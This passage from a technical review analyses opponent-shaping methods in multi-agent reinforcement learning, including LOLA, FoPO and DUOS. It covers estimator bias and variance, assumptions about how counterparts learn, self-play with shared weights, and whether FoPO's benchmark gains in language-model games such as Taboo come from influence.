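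Part of the reason is that the noise grows quickly with the length of the game. Suppose each agent makes $n$ replies in a dialogue and the only reward, 1 or −1, comes at the end. An ordinary policy gradient multiplies that reward by a sum of $n$ log-probability gradients. If these are uncorrelated, its variance grows in proportion to $n$. The mixed derivative multiplies the reward by two such sums, so it contains $n^2$ products and its variance grows in proportion to $n^2$. FoPO pairs each reply only with the next one, so it keeps $n$ products. With five replies each, this cuts the variance by a factor of five. Omitting the terms behind threats and promises therefore makes FoPO's estimate less noisy, although its batches are still 250 times smaller than LOLA's.

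Having to infer the counterpart's parameters adds another source of error, because mistakes in the estimates make the gradient noisier and more biased. In Foerster and colleagues' Coin Game experiments, LOLA agents with the true parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while agents that inferred the parameters from observed moves did so about 60% of the time.

Estimating influence from returns doesn't require those parameters, but when the counterpart's learning rule is known, it is far noisier than an estimate that uses the rule. In the same matching-pennies example, suppose the counterpart learns from 16 games with $\eta = 0.1$ and the two agents then play 16 more. The exact shaping term is −0.0048. LOLA's product of averages, computed from the first 16 games alone, has a mean of −0.0045 and a standard deviation of about 0.0009. The return-based estimate adds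 up agent 1's log-probability gradients from those 16 games and multiplies the sum by its average reward in the later games. For a small step, this estimate is correct on average, but its standard deviation is about 0.4. Averaging about 7,000 such trials would reduce the standard deviation to the size of the shaping term.

Larger batches reduce the noise in LOLA's estimate, but they don't reliably help the return-based one. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) studies the same kind of estimate for a single agent that tunes its own learning process, and shows that the estimate's variance grows with the number of games in the learner's batch. Any of those games could have affected the later reward, so the estimator multiplies that reward by a sum over all of them. If the later reward averages 5, for example, that constant amplifies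 the noise in the whole sum.

Subtracting a constant from the later rewards would remove this amplification without introducing bias. Vuorio and colleagues prove that the usual refinement, a state-dependent baseline, does introduce bias here. The value of a state under the updated policy depends on the earlier games, so subtracting it also removes part of the influence the estimator is supposed to measure. They suggest instead giving this part of the gradient a weight below one, which reduces the variance but adds some bias.

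### Which counterpart step to differentiate

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an accurate estimate, because the counterpart learns from sampled games. One can treat its update as either the exact gradient step $\eta\nabla_2 V_2$ or the noisy step it actually takes.

*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) measures bias relative to the exact step and treats LOLA as one of its four main cases. A program can only simulate a noisy version of that step, and it then evaluates agent 1's gradient at the resulting parameters. Even if the noisy step is right on average, the gradient usually isn't, because averaging a curved function's values over noisy inputs gives a different result from evaluating the function at the average input. The paper calls this compositional bias. For a single look-ahead step, its upper bound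 on the bias is proportional to the learning rate and to the noise in the step, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sampled games. With everything else equal, using LOLA-DiCE's 64 games instead of 4,000 makes the bound about eight times as large.

Liu and colleagues propose reusing games from earlier policies to make the simulated step less noisy. They tested this with LOLA-DiCE in the prisoner's dilemma and report that corrections of this kind substantially reduced compositional bias and raised rewards. FoPO does not have this bias because it never evaluates anything at the counterpart's simulated new parameters. It relies instead on a first-order Taylor expansion, which becomes inaccurate when the step is large.

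Vuorio and colleagues argue for the noisy step, because that is what a learner with finite data takes. In their setting, the right gradient combines ordinary backpropagation through the sampled update with a sampling correction, which gives earlier actions credit for later returns. They conclude that DiCE and similar methods, which estimate the second derivative of the expected return, add a term that doesn't belong in this gradient. They call it surprising that this makes the estimate more biased, since those methods were meant to remove bias.

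Their criticism does not apply directly to opponent shaping, where ordinary backpropagation through a sampled update captures none of the agent's influence on its counterpart. That influence is entirely in the sampling correction, which methods like COALA-PG estimate from returns. LOLA-DiCE has no sampling correction and captures the influence through the DiCE term. Without that term, the agent would anticipate its counterpart but not shape it. Using both the DiCE term and the sampling correction would count the influence twice. For small steps, either one alone gives the same shaping term, and the choice matters mainly when the counterpart's steps are large or noisy.

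Looking further ahead makes accuracy harder to predict. Differentiating through hundreds of updates takes too much memory, so programs usually backpropagate through only the last few. This is also called truncation, but it is unrelated to dropping the anticipation term. Vuorio and colleagues see no reason why the bias should shrink steadily as the window grows. In their experiments, adding the sampling correction to these truncated gradients led to better solutions, but it increased the variance and did not always reduce the bias. Beyond a certain point, the corrected gradient became noisier than evolution strategies. This may be another reason why Khan and colleagues' Shaper did well with evolution strategies, which don't differentiate through updates.

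A simpler estimate can be more accurate when data is limited. *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) compares first-order and second-order estimates on a small problem with a known exact answer. With few samples, the first-order estimate was more accurate because it had less variance. As the number of samples grew, the second-order estimate became more accurate because more data could not remove the first-order estimate's bias.

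Ordinary PPO can be seen as the simplest estimate of the one-step gradient because it sets the whole correction to zero, which introduces bias but no extra noise. A correction estimated from batches of 16 is more accurate than zero only if its variance is low enough, and Wang and colleagues do not report that variance.

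## Whether the counterpart learns as the objective assumes

Every influence term includes a forecast of how agent 1's behaviour will change what the counterpart learns or does. If the counterpart uses a different learning rule or takes smaller steps than the forecast assumes, or has stopped learning, agent 1 trains for influence it doesn't have. More data makes the influence estimate less noisy but doesn't correct a wrong model of the counterpart.

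### What each approach assumes

| Approach | Assumed behaviour of the counterpart | Step size | Access agent 1 needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step methods (LOLA, SOS, FoPO) | takes one naive gradient step | set by hand | parameters and rewards |
| COLA | takes a shaping step consistent with agent 1's | set by hand | parameters and payoff function |
| Returns over many updates (M-FOS, Shaper, COALA-PG) | learns like the counterparts met in training | the same as in training | thousands of fresh counterparts |
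| Values and advantages (LOQA, Advantage Alignment) | prefers actions that are worth more to it | none | rewards, during training |

The step size in the first two rows is a guess. Willi and colleagues note that LOLA's look-ahead rate is the learning rate that the agent assumes for its counterpart, which may differ from the real one. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, this difference can reverse what agent 1 learns. With $k = 0.8$ and $y = 0.5$, agent 1's own-gradient term was −0.50 and its shaping term was $2.4\eta$, so their sum changes sign at about $\eta = 0.21$. If agent 1 assumes a step of 0.3, the shaping term is 0.72 and agent 1 learns to reciprocate more. If the counterpart's real step is 0.03, the shaping term should be only 0.072, and an agent that knew this would learn to reciprocate less.

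So a one-step agent may cooperate only because it overestimates how fast its counterpart learns. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a large $\eta$ crudely accounts for the updates the counterpart will make after its next one. For example, ten steps of 0.03 add up to roughly one step of 0.3.

Methods that learn from returns avoid this guess, but what they learn depends on the counterparts they trained with. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) studies an agent that knows only that its counterpart uses one of a family of learning rules, each with a memory of $m$ rounds. For each candidate rule, the agent works out a sequence of moves that would earn the highest payoff in its last $m$ rounds. It then treats the choice between these sequences as a bandit problem, trying them out and gradually favouring those with higher payoffs. This guarantees a total payoff over $T$ rounds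 of about half the best achievable, minus a loss that grows like $\sqrt{|\mathcal{F}|mT}$, where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate rules. The loss per round shrinks over time, but a long list of candidates makes the agent slow to find a good sequence.

The value-based methods assume the least about learning, but they make a stronger assumption about behaviour. Piche and colleagues point out that language models bring social norms from their earlier training. A model that cooperates because of these norms may not respond much when agent 1 changes the value of cooperation. Their version of Advantage Alignment uses the other agent's advantages only during training.

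### One model in both roles

In self-play, Wang and colleagues control the weights, rewards and learning rule of both roles, which seems to remove most of this uncertainty. But FoPO forecasts the update of a separate learner, and self-play doesn't have one.

FoPO's derivation computes the counterpart's step, $\Delta\theta = \eta\nabla_2\mathcal{O}_2$, on the shared weights but applies it only to the counterpart's role. If the model really took this step, both roles would change, and agent 1's objective would become

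$$\mathcal{O}_1(\theta + \Delta\theta,\ \theta + \Delta\theta) \approx \mathcal{O}_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_2\mathcal{O}_2)^\top\nabla_2\mathcal{O}_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_2\mathcal{O}_2)^\top\nabla_1\mathcal{O}_1.$$

FoPO keeps the first correction and omits the second, which is the inner product of the two roles' gradients. This inner product is positive if training in the counterpart's role also improves the model in agent 1's role. Both corrections are proportional to $\eta$, so there is no general reason to expect the omitted one to be smaller. In Taboo, for instance, attackers and defenders both rely on word associations, so practice in one role could well affect the other.

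The forecast differs from the real step in two more ways. Training updates the weights for both roles, so agent 1's own learning also changes the counterpart, and the forecast omits this change. The step sizes also differ. The forecast uses $\eta = 0.1$, while the learning rate is $10^{-5}$ and the AdamW optimiser rescales each weight's gradient. If a gradient of length 1 were spread evenly over eight billion weights, the forecast would move each weight by about $10^{-6}$, whereas AdamW's first steps would move each by about $10^{-5}$.

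FoPO's correction could still be useful in self-play, even if the forecast is wrong. When both agents have the same return $V$, the exact shaping term is

$$\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V)\,\nabla_2 V = \eta\,\nabla_1\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\nabla_2 V\rVert^2\right).$$

It moves agent 1 towards behaviour that gives the counterpart a longer gradient, and therefore more to learn. When the returns are opposite, the sign flips, and agent 1 moves towards behaviour that leaves the counterpart little to gain by changing. This would help in Taboo even against an opponent that never learns, because a strategy that is hard to improve against is also hard to exploit. (This holds for the exact shaping term, which FoPO's program may not compute.)

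The benefit is less clear in cooperative games. *CoSTA* (2026) describes a question-answering system in which one model plays both coordinator and worker, with a shared reward for the final answer. The paper proves that the gradient of the shared return is the sum of the two roles' gradients. Ordinary self-play therefore already improves both roles together, including in Cooperative RSA, and the shaping term can at best speed this up.

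For competitive games, matching pennies with $V_1 = uv$ and $V_2 = -uv$ shows how sharing weights affects the correction. Suppose a weight change that moves one role's lean towards heads by one unit moves the other's by $c$. The roles are separate agents if $c = 0$ and identical if $c = 1$. Together, both roles' ordinary gradient steps change $u$ by $\alpha(v - cu)$ and $v$ by $\alpha(cv - u)$. The table gives the factor by which each round of training multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium, with $\alpha = \eta = 0.5$. For $c = 0.5$ this is an average, because the distance also oscillates as the agents circle.

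| Overlap $c$ | Ordinary self-play | With the truncated correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The correction brings the model to the equilibrium at every level of overlap, and does so fastest when the roles are identical. At least in this game, sharing weights makes the forecast wrong but does not make the update harmful.

In the last row, ordinary self-play makes no progress because the two roles' gradients cancel. This can also happen in language models. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) considers scoring the same output in a zero-sum game twice, once as the row player's and once as the column player's. It proves that if both scores go into the same normalisation group, the strategic gradient is exactly zero, because every push towards an output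 meets an equal push away from it. The paper avoids the problem by having the model propose strategies for both players and rewarding it for getting close to an equilibrium. FoPO avoids this exact cancellation because each role writes its own replies under its own prompt.

In a game of mixed interests, such as a single-round prisoner's dilemma with $V_1 = 2y - x$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two players' rates of cooperation, each role's gradient with respect to its own rate is −1, so self-play trains the model to defect. But if the model plays both roles identically with shared weights, raising $x$ raises $y$ equally, and each role would gain a point for every unit of cooperation. Self-play excludes this effect by design, because the finished model may have to play against a different agent. A model trained as if its counterpart would change with it would cooperate with its copy, but any other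 agent could easily exploit it. FoPO's correction makes no difference here, since the mixed derivatives are zero.

Self-play also has an advantage that doesn't depend on any forecast. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) explains that it gives a model an automatic curriculum, because the opponent gets stronger as soon as the model does. But the model may become good only against its current self. Piche and colleagues address this by sometimes drawing the opponent from a store of earlier versions of the model. These versions add variety, but they don't learn, so no shaping term describes them.

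### Recorded dialogues and fixed opponents

Wang and colleagues record all dialogues before reinforcement learning starts. In a live game, agent 1 influences the counterpart's learning by changing which dialogues take place. Recorded dialogues are fixed, so agent 1 can influence what the counterpart learns from them only through the weight each dialogue gets in the counterpart's update.

FoPO's forecast uses the joint ratio $r_1 r_2$, which implies that the counterpart learns more from dialogues that agent 1's new policy makes more likely. But the counterpart's ordinary update in the published formula is the gradient of $r_2 \hat A_2$, which does not contain $r_1$, so what the counterpart learns from a given dialogue does not depend on what agent 1 has learned. Agent 1 therefore lacks the influence that FoPO rewards, except through the shared weights and the correction itself. Weighting the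 counterpart's update by the joint ratio or playing new dialogues between updates would restore this influence.

Wang and colleagues keep all weights fixed when they test the finished models, so no counterpart is learning then either. They pair trained models with each other in 1,000 games of each kind, then test them on games from a separate benchmark. The training can still be useful against fixed opponents. LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat by anticipating a learning counterpart, and tit-for-tat does well against many opponents that never learn. A fixed policy can also shape a learner. When Piche and colleagues trained a naive learner against a frozen model that had been trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner moved towards cooperation instead of exploiting the model.

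The experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues come closer to the setting that influence terms describe, because there is another learner to influence. Their two language-model agents have separate trainable weights. The naive agent updates with PPO after each 20-round episode, while the shaper updates only at the end of each five-episode trial. The shaper's prompt contains the last moves and a running count of past outcomes, which show how its counterpart's behaviour is changing.

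### An update rule that reads only its own experience

Lee and colleagues tried to do without any model of the counterpart. In their method, Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS), a second network, the meta-network, learns the rule that the agent uses to update its policy. This learned rule replaces hand-written ones such as PPO or LOLA.

In the matrix games, the policy gives a probability for the opening round and for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. After every 20-round match, the meta-network receives a summary of how often each of these five situations came up, what the counterpart tended to do in it, what the agent's own policy was and how much the agent earned. The network also has access to the agent's own payoffs and keeps a memory of earlier matches. It then outputs a change to the log-odds of the agent's action in each situation. It never receives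 the counterpart's parameters, policy, rewards or learning rule.

Lee and colleagues trained the meta-network on lifetimes of 100 matches, each starting from a random policy. They added random noise to its updates and reinforced the changes that led to higher returns than in three other lifetimes with the same start. This avoids differentiating through anyone's learning. Of the counterparts, 40% were copies of the agent, 40% were naive learners, and 20% were agents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. In six further rounds, they trained new opponents to exploit the current rule and added them to the mix. DUOS therefore still needs many simulated counterparts, but only before it is deployed.

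DUOS was compared with other methods in five games. In each game, the method with the highest average reward scores 1 and the one with the lowest scores 0. The LOLA and POLA variants fit a model of the counterpart's policy to its observed moves. They also use both players' payoffs and assume that the counterpart is a naive learner.

| Method | Mean, all five | Mean, four matrix games | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game |
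|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 0.815 | 0.849 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.680 |
| Shaper | 0.713 | 0.641 | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| M-FOS | 0.614 | 0.557 | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.844 |
| Naive learner | 0.391 | 0.414 | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.868 | 0.637 | 0.302 |
| LOLA variant | – | 0.642 | 0.659 | 0.350 | 0.690 | 0.868 | – |
| POLA variant | – | 0.506 | 0.386 | 0.708 | 0.005 | 0.925 | – |

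DUOS came first overall even though it had less information about its counterparts than any other entrant except Shaper, and played Chicken and the Stag Hunt with the rule it had learned for the prisoner's dilemma. But the scoring exaggerates small differences, such as the one in Chicken, where the best entrant earned 1.56 per round and the worst 1.34. Scores also depend on who takes part. The naive learner's Chicken score rose from 0.196 to 0.868 when Lee and colleagues added Shaper to that game. DUOS led the five-game average with or without Shaper in Chicken.

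The raw rewards show which outcomes were cooperative. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

| Counterpart of DUOS | DUOS earns | Counterpart earns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 | cooperation |
| LOLA variant | 2.58 | 2.76 | mostly cooperation |
| Reciprocator | 2.53 | 1.82 | some exploitation by DUOS |
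| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 | exploitation by DUOS |
| Shaper | 1.93 | 2.13 | mixed |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 | mixed |
| COALA-PG reconstruction | 1.61 | 1.62 | mixed |
| POLA variant | 1.28 | 1.48 | mostly mutual defection |

Much of DUOS's lead in this game comes from exploiting the naive learner. DUOS averaged 2.18 and the second-place LOLA variant averaged 1.96, but without the matches against the naive learner, the averages would be 1.93 and 1.83. By contrast, the LOLA variant earned 2.90 against the same learner, which earned 2.60. The variant's look-ahead rate matched the learner's real step size, so in this game a correct model of the counterpart led to a milder outcome than no model.

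DUOS's success against the naive learner also didn't depend on prior information about that learner's speed, since the tournament's naive learner took larger steps than any used in DUOS's training.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether DUOS was steering the naive learner. At the start of a lifetime, both players cooperated in about half the rounds. By the last match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When they replayed these lifetimes with DUOS using its final policy, frozen, from the first match onwards, the naive learner ended up cooperating in 14.1% of rounds. DUOS's reward in the last match was 1.37, down from 4.39 in the original lifetimes.

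The learner's cooperation therefore came from the way DUOS's policy changed over time. The final policy alone could not produce it, which makes sense because that policy mostly defects and gives the learner little reason to cooperate. The test doesn't show whether DUOS adjusts to each learner or follows much the same path every time, first rewarding cooperation and then exploiting it. Replaying one lifetime's sequence of policies against a different learner would help to tell these apart. Either way, the influence hurt the naive learner, which averaged 0.90 per round over its lifetime, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

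DUOS cooperated with copies of itself in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end, and copies from different training runs also learned to cooperate. This is weaker evidence that self-interested agents shape each other into cooperation, because training credited both copies with the average of their returns. The meta-network was therefore learning to maximise a shared reward in the 40% of lifetimes spent in self-play.

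In Chicken, two agents that try to exploit each other can both do badly. M-FOS, Shaper and DUOS all went straight and mostly crashed. When Lee and colleagues trained DUOS on Chicken itself, it learned to give way. Its reward against M-FOS rose from 0.11 to 0.98 per round, but M-FOS gained far more.

#### Reproductions and the Coin Game

Lee and colleagues checked each rival method against its original results before the tournament. They excluded Advantage Alignment and LOQA, so the tournament provides little evidence about the value-based approach. Advantage Alignment has no released code for its prisoner's dilemma experiment, and none of six runs of a rebuilt version reproduced the published policy. LOQA succeeded in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with those in its released code.

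Other methods were included with reservations. Shaper fell slightly short of its target in the prisoner's dilemma, while M-FOS did better in the Coin Game than its paper reports. Reciprocator passed its prisoner's dilemma check in all eight runs with its released code and in none with its published formula. Its Coin Game check was uninformative, because a pair of naive learners also passed it.

The COALA-PG reconstruction learned to shape naive learners but failed to reproduce the cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues found in mixed groups. COALA-PG has no released code, so the failure may be due to the reconstruction. The mixed-group result still lacks independent confirmation, which matters because it is central to their account of how extortion turns into cooperation.

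DUOS's success in matrix games did not carry over to the Coin Game, the one larger game in the study, where it did not learn to shape. The Coin Game has too many states to adjust each one separately, so the meta-network could only multiply the ordinary policy-gradient step by a number between −1 and 1, depending on which coins the players had last picked up. It learned multipliers between 0.99 and 1.00, which make the update almost the same as the ordinary policy gradient. DUOS came third of five with 0.048 per step. Its self-play score was the highest among the entrants, but at 0.014 per step it was barely above the zero that two agents average by taking every coin.

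### Partners that adapt within a game

All the counterparts discussed so far learn by changing their weights between games. A sequence model can also adapt during a game, by using what has already happened to infer which counterpart it is playing. This is called in-context learning, and it continues after training ends and the weights are fixed.

In February 2026, Weis and colleagues showed that this kind of adaptation can lead to cooperation without any built-in model of the counterpart's learning. They trained small recurrent networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, and was not told which kind of partner it had. The agents learned to cooperate with each other, both with a standard actor-critic method and with a new method in which the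 network predicts the rest of the game and favours actions with higher predicted rewards.

The uncertainty about the partner was essential. When Weis and colleagues gave agents the fixed partner's strategy, or a signal that the partner was another learner, the learning agents ended in mutual defection. Agents that could identify their partner from the start did not need to infer its identity from its moves, so they did not develop the habit of adapting that the other agent could have shaped.

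Weis and colleagues then built up the process in stages, using the prediction-based method:

1. An agent trained only against random fixed strategies learned to identify its partner during the game and adapt to it.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, pushing the frozen agent into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then through weight updates, and they ended up cooperating.

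Adaptation alone made an agent exploitable, and cooperation appeared only when both sides could exploit each other. Meulemans and colleagues had described the same route, but with a naive learner's updates instead of in-context learning. The third stage was less reliable with the actor-critic method, where some pairs moved towards cooperation and later fell back into defection. The evidence comes from small networks in a single game. The researchers did not hard-code a learning rule, but they did choose the mix of partners.

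A language model can still learn in context when its weights are fixed, as they are in the tests of FoPO. For example, a Taboo defender can become suspicious halfway through a dialogue. FoPO's forecast of a weight update doesn't describe that change, but it doesn't need to, because the defender's reaction happens within the dialogue and affects its outcome, so the ordinary policy gradient already includes its effect.

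## Whether the gains in language models come from influence

Language models trained with an influence term usually score higher than models trained without one. But the term also changes how far each update moves the weights and which dialogues count most, so a higher score doesn't show that influence caused the gain. FoPO is the hardest case to judge because Wang and colleagues never test it against a counterpart that is still learning.

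### What FoPO's two games teach

In Cooperative RSA, each object on the list has binary features, such as wet or dry and rough or smooth. After each clue, the listener names the objects that still fit, and the players fail if the listener ever rules out the target.

Suppose the list contains three circles, one of them rough, and the speaker says "circle". A literal listener keeps all three. A rational listener works out that a speaker who meant the rough circle would have said "rough", and keeps only the two smooth ones. The rational listener is reasoning about another agent, but about what the speaker means now rather than what the speaker will learn from the game.

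The reward depends on how close the dialogue's length is to the number of turns two rational players would need. If that number is two and the target has four features, finishing in two turns earns 1, finishing in three earns 0.25 and finishing in four earns almost nothing. A lucky guess after one turn also earns 0.25, so the reward favours rational play over luck.

Wang and colleagues made 15,000 dialogues for the supervised stage. They computed each rational move with Bayes' rule, then had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 phrase it as conversation. The model therefore sees thousands of worked examples of this reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. The two stages use different feature words, so the model can't succeed by memorising those words.

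In Competitive Taboo, the attacker loses by saying the secret word, and the defender gets only one guess, so a wrong guess loses the game. Of the 32,000 supervised dialogues, 23,000 are GPT-4 games released with *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the rest by playing against themselves.

FoPO competes with four other ways of continuing from supervised training:

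- PPO, which is FoPO without the correction.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which plays several dialogues from the same starting point and takes each one's reward relative to the group average as its advantage.
- ArCHer, the hierarchical method.
- In-context tuning, which uses no rewards and trains the model to imitate dialogues with further examples in the prompt.

A fifth entrant, GR.FoPO, adds FoPO's correction to GRPO. No other opponent-shaping method takes part.

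### Results in the training games

When the trained models played each other in Cooperative RSA, pairs that included a FoPO model earned more, and the improvement was slightly larger when that model was the listener. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the listener's inference, which determines how quickly a game ends. Better reasoning would explain the result at least as well as influence would, since the speaker is mainly the one who sets up the other player's next move.

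In Taboo, FoPO and GR.FoPO won clearly more often than the other methods, both as attacker and as defender, so the correction helped with both PPO and GRPO. GRPO beat PPO, and GR.FoPO beat FoPO.

In Cooperative RSA, the model trained with GRPO often collapsed into repeating one token, with or without the correction. Wang and colleagues suspect that the group average causes this, because it gives a negative advantage to a successful dialogue that took slightly longer than the others in its group.

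### Transfer to other games

A broader test uses seven games from γ-Bench, a set of classic game-theory problems for language models. The table shows scores after training on both Cooperative RSA and Taboo.

| Game | What the players do | Llama, PPO | Llama, FoPO | Qwen, PPO | Qwen, FoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | guess two thirds of the average guess | 78.29 | 80.47 | 93.88 | 94.12 |
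| Bar | decide whether to visit a bar that is only fun when uncrowded | 72.00 | 72.83 | 43.83 | 52.33 |
| Dollar | claim shares of a sum, and get nothing if the claims exceed it | 60.99 | 64.61 | 85.79 | 87.85 |
| Diner | choose cheap or expensive dishes when splitting the bill | 97.80 | 98.40 | 32.40 | 32.70 |
| Auction | submit sealed bids | 12.51 | 13.27 | 11.73 | 11.76 |
| Battle | choose whom to shoot at in a contest to survive | 25.80 | 32.94 | 84.00 | 87.29 |
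| Pirate | vote on how to divide gold | 49.58 | 58.05 | 83.07 | 84.04 |
| Average | | 56.71 | 60.08 | 62.10 | 64.30 |

FoPO scored higher in every game, but most of the gain came from a few games. Battle and Pirate account for two thirds of Llama's improvement, and Bar alone accounts for more than half of Qwen's.

For Qwen, which games improved also depended on the training data. After training on Taboo alone, FoPO's biggest lead over PPO was 13.2 points in Dollar, and it trailed PPO by 4.4 in Battle. After training on Cooperative RSA alone, it led by 7.9 in Dollar and trailed by 6.7 in Diner. A general skill of foreseeing what others will do should help in roughly the same games each time. Llama comes closer to this pattern, since FoPO's lead in Battle was between 6.9 and 7.9 points after each of the three kinds of training.

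Wang and colleagues ran each game five times and give averages without spreads, so it is hard to tell which of these changes exceed the noise. The overall direction is more convincing. FoPO had a higher average than PPO for both models after each of five kinds of training, and GR.FoPO beat GRPO in both available comparisons. These twelve results aren't independent, but luck is unlikely to explain all of them.

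#### An error in the starting score

The published average for untrained Qwen is 51.49, but its seven scores average 57.75. (For untrained Llama, the published 51.90 should be 51.53.) The Qwen error doesn't affect the comparison between FoPO and PPO, but it makes the training data look much more useful than it was. Supervised training on both games raised Qwen's average to 60.96, a gain of 3.2 points instead of 9.5.

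The correction also shows that untrained Qwen scored higher than both GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote the training dialogues and averaged 56.01 and 57.39. This contradicts Wang and colleagues, who describe the two larger models' scores as consistently higher than those of the untrained models and conclude that their structured rules made the data better than plain imitation of the larger models would have.

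PPO was a weak baseline for Llama. Supervised training raised Llama's score from 51.53 to 57.23, and PPO then lowered it to 56.71. FoPO scored 3.4 points higher than PPO, but 2.9 points higher than the supervised model that both started from. For Qwen, PPO added 1.1 points to the supervised model's score and FoPO added 3.3.

### Training games with little to influence

Wang and colleagues also trained models on 20 Questions and Guess My City, in which one player asks questions to identify an object or a city. They chose these games as a contrast because the games require deduction but no explicit reasoning about a counterpart's actions. The answerer only has to be accurate, so the questioner gains little from shaping what the answerer learns. If influence explains FoPO's advantage, that advantage should be smaller in these games.

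| Training games | Llama: FoPO's lead over PPO | Qwen: FoPO's lead over PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative RSA | 3.13 | 1.28 |
| Taboo | 2.46 | 1.75 |
| Cooperative RSA and Taboo | 3.37 | 2.20 |
| 20 Questions | 0.70 | 2.22 |
| Guess My City | 1.10 | 2.44 |

After training on the question games, the lead does shrink for Llama, but for Qwen it is as large as after training on both strategic games. The amount of data complicates the comparison, since reinforcement learning used only 240 words or cities for each question game and thousands of dialogues for the others. Llama's smaller lead may reflect less training. Qwen's result is harder to explain by influence, because Qwen benefited as much from far less data and from games with almost nobody to influence.

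Wang and colleagues say their results show that foresight optimisation generalises to other kinds of task. A simpler reading is that the correction usefully reweights PPO's gradient. Scaling each step by how well the dialogue went for the counterpart could improve training by emphasising some dialogues over others, whether or not the counterpart learns anything.

In the question games, much of the benefit for Qwen came from recovering performance that it had lost during supervised training. This training, on 20 Questions, lowered its average from 57.75 to 55.09. PPO raised the average to 55.68 and FoPO to 57.90, which is about where it had been before any training.

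### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing control is a correction computed from mismatched pairs. It would combine agent 1's reply with a counterpart's answer from a different dialogue in the batch, then rescale the result to the size of FoPO's usual correction. If this version also beat PPO, the gain would come from the size of the steps or from added noise. The test would take no more compute than another FoPO run.

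If shuffling removed the gain, that would show that the pairing matters, but it wouldn't prove that influence caused the gain, because the two replies in a real pair also share an outcome. In a Taboo game with a winner, the players' rewards always have opposite signs, and shuffling destroys this relationship along with any influence.

A further control could keep the correction's dependence on the game's outcome but remove the counterpart's gradient. In both training games, the counterpart's reward is a fixed multiple of agent 1's, so the control could calculate the correction from agent 1's reward alone, using a constant in place of the length of the counterpart's gradient. The result would be PPO with a slightly different reward, which in Taboo would make ties more attractive relative to decided games. If this control did as well as FoPO, the counterpart's gradient would be contributing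 nothing.

A fair comparison also requires tuning PPO as much as FoPO. Wang and colleagues tried several foresight weights for FoPO, a setting PPO doesn't have. Trying as many learning rates for PPO would show how much of the gain comes from tuning an extra setting.

A comparison with LOLA would test FoPO's shortcuts. Both use the same truncated rule, but LOLA's sampled estimator covers influence between all turns of a dialogue and averages each factor before multiplying. If LOLA's version did better with the same data, FoPO's restriction to neighbouring replies would be hurting its performance. If LOLA's version did worse, the likely cause would be noise, given FoPO's batches of 16.

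Restoring the anticipation term would reveal little in these two games because it would only roughly double the correction. This comparison requires a game where the players' interests partly conflict, such as negotiation, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

### What self-play achieves without an influence term

Training on Taboo can improve a model's performance on other tasks without any influence term. Cheng and colleagues first taught LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B to imitate GPT-4's games, then had each play against itself and applied reinforcement learning to the recorded results. Over three rounds of this process, both models improved on a broad range of reasoning benchmarks. FoPO's training follows the same plan, so transfer from Taboo to other tasks is not evidence for influence, and only FoPO's lead over PPO bears on the question.

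Self-play can also produce large gains in a strategic game without teaching strategy. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) used Deal or No Deal, in which two players negotiate over books, hats and balls that each values differently. In each of up to ten rounds, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself and was then trained on the dialogues with above-average scores.

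| Version of the game | Self-play, before | Self-play, after | With humans, before | With humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player keeps its own score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Players share the total score | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the model learning to follow the rules. The untrained model reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games, often failing because it made invalid proposals or invented items. After training, it reached agreement in more than 90%. Liao and colleagues found no sign that it had learned high-level strategy or negotiating tactics.

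FoPO's supervised stage should remove most errors of this kind in the training games. When Liao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on example games first, self-play added much less. The score with humans rose from 11.0 to 11.7 in the cooperative version and from 4.2 to 5.8 in the other version. But γ-Bench uses games the model hasn't trained on, so better rule-following could still raise its scores. Counting invalid answers from the PPO and FoPO models would test this.

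In a strictly competitive version of Deal or No Deal, self-play taught the model to reach agreements with itself but did not improve its results against GPT-4. This is a reason to give less weight to FoPO's Taboo victories, since those came against models with the same starting point and similar training. It doesn't apply to the γ-Bench results.

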